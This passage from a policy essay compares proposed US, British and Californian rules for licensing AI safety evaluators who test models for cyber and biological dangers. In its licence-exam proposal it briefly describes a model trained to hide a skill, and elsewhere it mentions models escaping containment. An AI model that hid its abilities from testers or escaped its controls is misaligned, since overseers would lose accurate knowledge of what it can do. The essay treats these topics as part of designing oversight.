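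The British measure works as an exception to a ban. For most dangerous biology and hacking, there is no equivalent ban on asking a model for help, so a licensing law would have to create one. That ban would also be harder to define, because a court can decide whether an image is illegal by looking at it, but whether an answer about a virus is dangerous depends on what the reader already knows.

### The American bills

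The main American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and does not appear to have advanced since.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license private evaluators. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the developer controls catastrophic risks well enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh those risks. Specialists in biology or hacking are an odd choice to make this judgment, since they may have no idea what a model is worth to the economy.

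An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing and then go to court.

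When the danger is not imminent, the bill does not appear to require a developer to follow its evaluator's advice. The developer must respond within 14 days, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on the response. A developer willing to publish a redacted version of an unfavourable report could still release the model.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the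 same figures but lets the Secretary act before a court rules.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. But Hashim says the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

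Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June. But the FRONTIER Act also gives developers a way to go to court, without letting evaluators certify themselves. The draft also looks weaker than what Anthropic asked for that summer. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority for the government to block or delay dangerous releases.

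Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

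A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Hawley calls "pretty modest", comes closer to public testing. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy to assess AI risks and inform federal oversight, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). As introduced, it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in the programme.

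California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers, though a voluntary scheme like SB 813's might still be allowed.

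| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | Who approves them | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private evaluators | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Nobody, since they certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | A programme in the Energy Department | The Energy Department | The law itself, if the developer refuses to take part |
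| California's SB 813, as introduced | Private bodies, for developers that volunteer | The state's attorney general | Nobody new |

All four would leave developers free to test their own models. Even under the FRONTIER Act, an unlicensed firm could run the same tests to elicit dangerous abilities as a licensed one, but it could not provide the assessment that the largest developers need.

### What an elicitation licence could require

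A licence for elicitation would control who may use a model with reduced safeguards for cyber or biological tests. The FRONTIER Act's rules are detailed enough to serve as a starting point, although several would need changing.

**Competence.** Under the bill, an applicant submits its methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new models. A regulator could add a practical exam in which it trains a model to play an obscure card game well but hide the skill, then sees how much of that skill the applicant can draw out. If the model can win 80% of its games and the applicant only gets it to win 45%, the applicant isn't ready to declare a model harmless. Biological and cyber licences should be separate, because a good virologist may know nothing about isolating a network.

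The bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. Applying this rule to elicitation would exclude every developer. But independence matters more for judging the results than for running the test. The law could therefore license elicitation and verification separately, and allow developers to hold only the elicitation licence.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose reasonable security rules on their evaluators. An elicitation licence would need to set its own minimum security rules, since developers can be careless too. Given the cyber incidents of 2026, these should include live monitoring and isolation that an inspector has tested by trying to break it. For biology, the rules should focus on who can open transcripts and what participants in uplift trials can take home.

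The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident puts lives at imminent risk. A licence should put these duties on whoever runs the test. It should also require them to report failed attacks, so that the regulator learns of a threat before an attack succeeds.

Licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is sensible, because few firms would assess a powerful model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But the wording might also protect an evaluator whose own test caused the catastrophe, while leaving it liable for smaller accidents. A better law would protect honest verdicts and require evaluators to insure against damage caused by their tests.

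The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if its plan was misleading, it lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its recommendation of an adequate fix. This would give evaluators a strong reason to be strict. An elicitation regulator would also need the power to suspend a licence for a few weeks, since it might hesitate to close a useful tester permanently over one accident.

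### A developer, a contractor and a public institute

Suppose a developer, a private contractor and a public institute all apply to test models for both cyber and biological dangers.

| Requirement | Developer | Contractor | Public institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Takes the exam on a model it did not build | May qualify for only one subject | Must show it can keep enough specialists |
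| Independence | Elicitation licence only | Both licences, if no client dominates its income | Both, if the regulator is in a separate body |
| Security | Inspection of its test systems | Inspection, including connections to its clients | The same inspection, with no exemption |
| Incident reports | To the regulator and anyone harmed | The same, plus every client using that test | The same, plus the developer |
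| Liability | Pays for damage itself | Carries insurance | The government pays |
| If suspended | Another licence holder takes over | Clients use another contractor | A second tester must be ready |

An inspector who tried to break out of the test systems at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI in June 2026 might have refused all three a licence. AISI, the public institute, would have needed the same repairs as the companies, so it should not receive a licence automatically.

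The developer's application is the hardest to judge, because the company needs to check its own safeguards but has a stake in the result. The best compromise seems to be giving the developer an elicitation licence and having a licensed verifier occasionally repeat its tests. The FRONTIER Act provides a similar check by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an evaluator's findings.

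A contractor has trouble proving its independence when it has few possible clients. If there were five large developers and it worked equally for all of them, each would provide 20% of its income. A rule that no client may provide more than 10% of a contractor's income would therefore exclude it, however honest it was. Paying contractors from a common fund, with the regulator assigning the work, would deal with the problem more directly.

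### Capture, cost and unlicensed researchers

Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer that picks its own evaluator can still look for the most lenient one that meets it. A regulator could also come to see the industry's interests as its own, particularly if it recruits most of its staff from the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress on whether evaluators remain independent. The report would help expose the problem, though only after some models had been released.

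Politicians can capture a licensing system too. The Commerce Secretary would both appoint the official who licenses evaluators and decide whether to suspend models. A hostile Secretary could use both powers against one company. In Britain, a minister could leave a charity that had been critical off the list of authorised testers. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would make either abuse harder.

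Small evaluators might not be able to afford a licence, and one of them might be the only group with the biologists a test needs. Suppose secure premises, inspections and insurance cost $400,000 a year. That would be 2% of income for a contractor earning $20 million but 40% for a nonprofit earning $1 million.

The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed evaluator subcontract specialised work to a small testing group. The subcontractor would still have to meet the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, so it would save the cost of applying for a licence but not much else. A government could help more by providing a secure site that small testers can book. Fees from developers could pay for the site, as the bill already charges large developers for the cost of registering them.

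A strict licensing law could also criminalise people who find problems by accident. A student might ask a public chatbot an ordinary question about a virus and discover that its safeguards don't work. If the law banned unlicensed elicitation, asking a second question to confirm the problem might be an offence.

Britain's image-software offence has defences that an AI law could borrow. One covers people who received the software unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another covers work to prevent or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove that this was their purpose, so a researcher who would probably win in court may still decide not to take the risk.

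In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy does not stop companies from suing them. SecureBio's proposed liability protection is for developers, so it would not help independent researchers either.

A licensing law should exempt tests on harmless subjects and ordinary use of public models. It should also protect anyone who comes across a dangerous ability, stops, reports it privately to the developer and the regulator, and does not pass the details on. Developers should not be able to sue such a person or close their account in retaliation. But anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and retrains it on hazardous biology would need a licence, however good their intentions.
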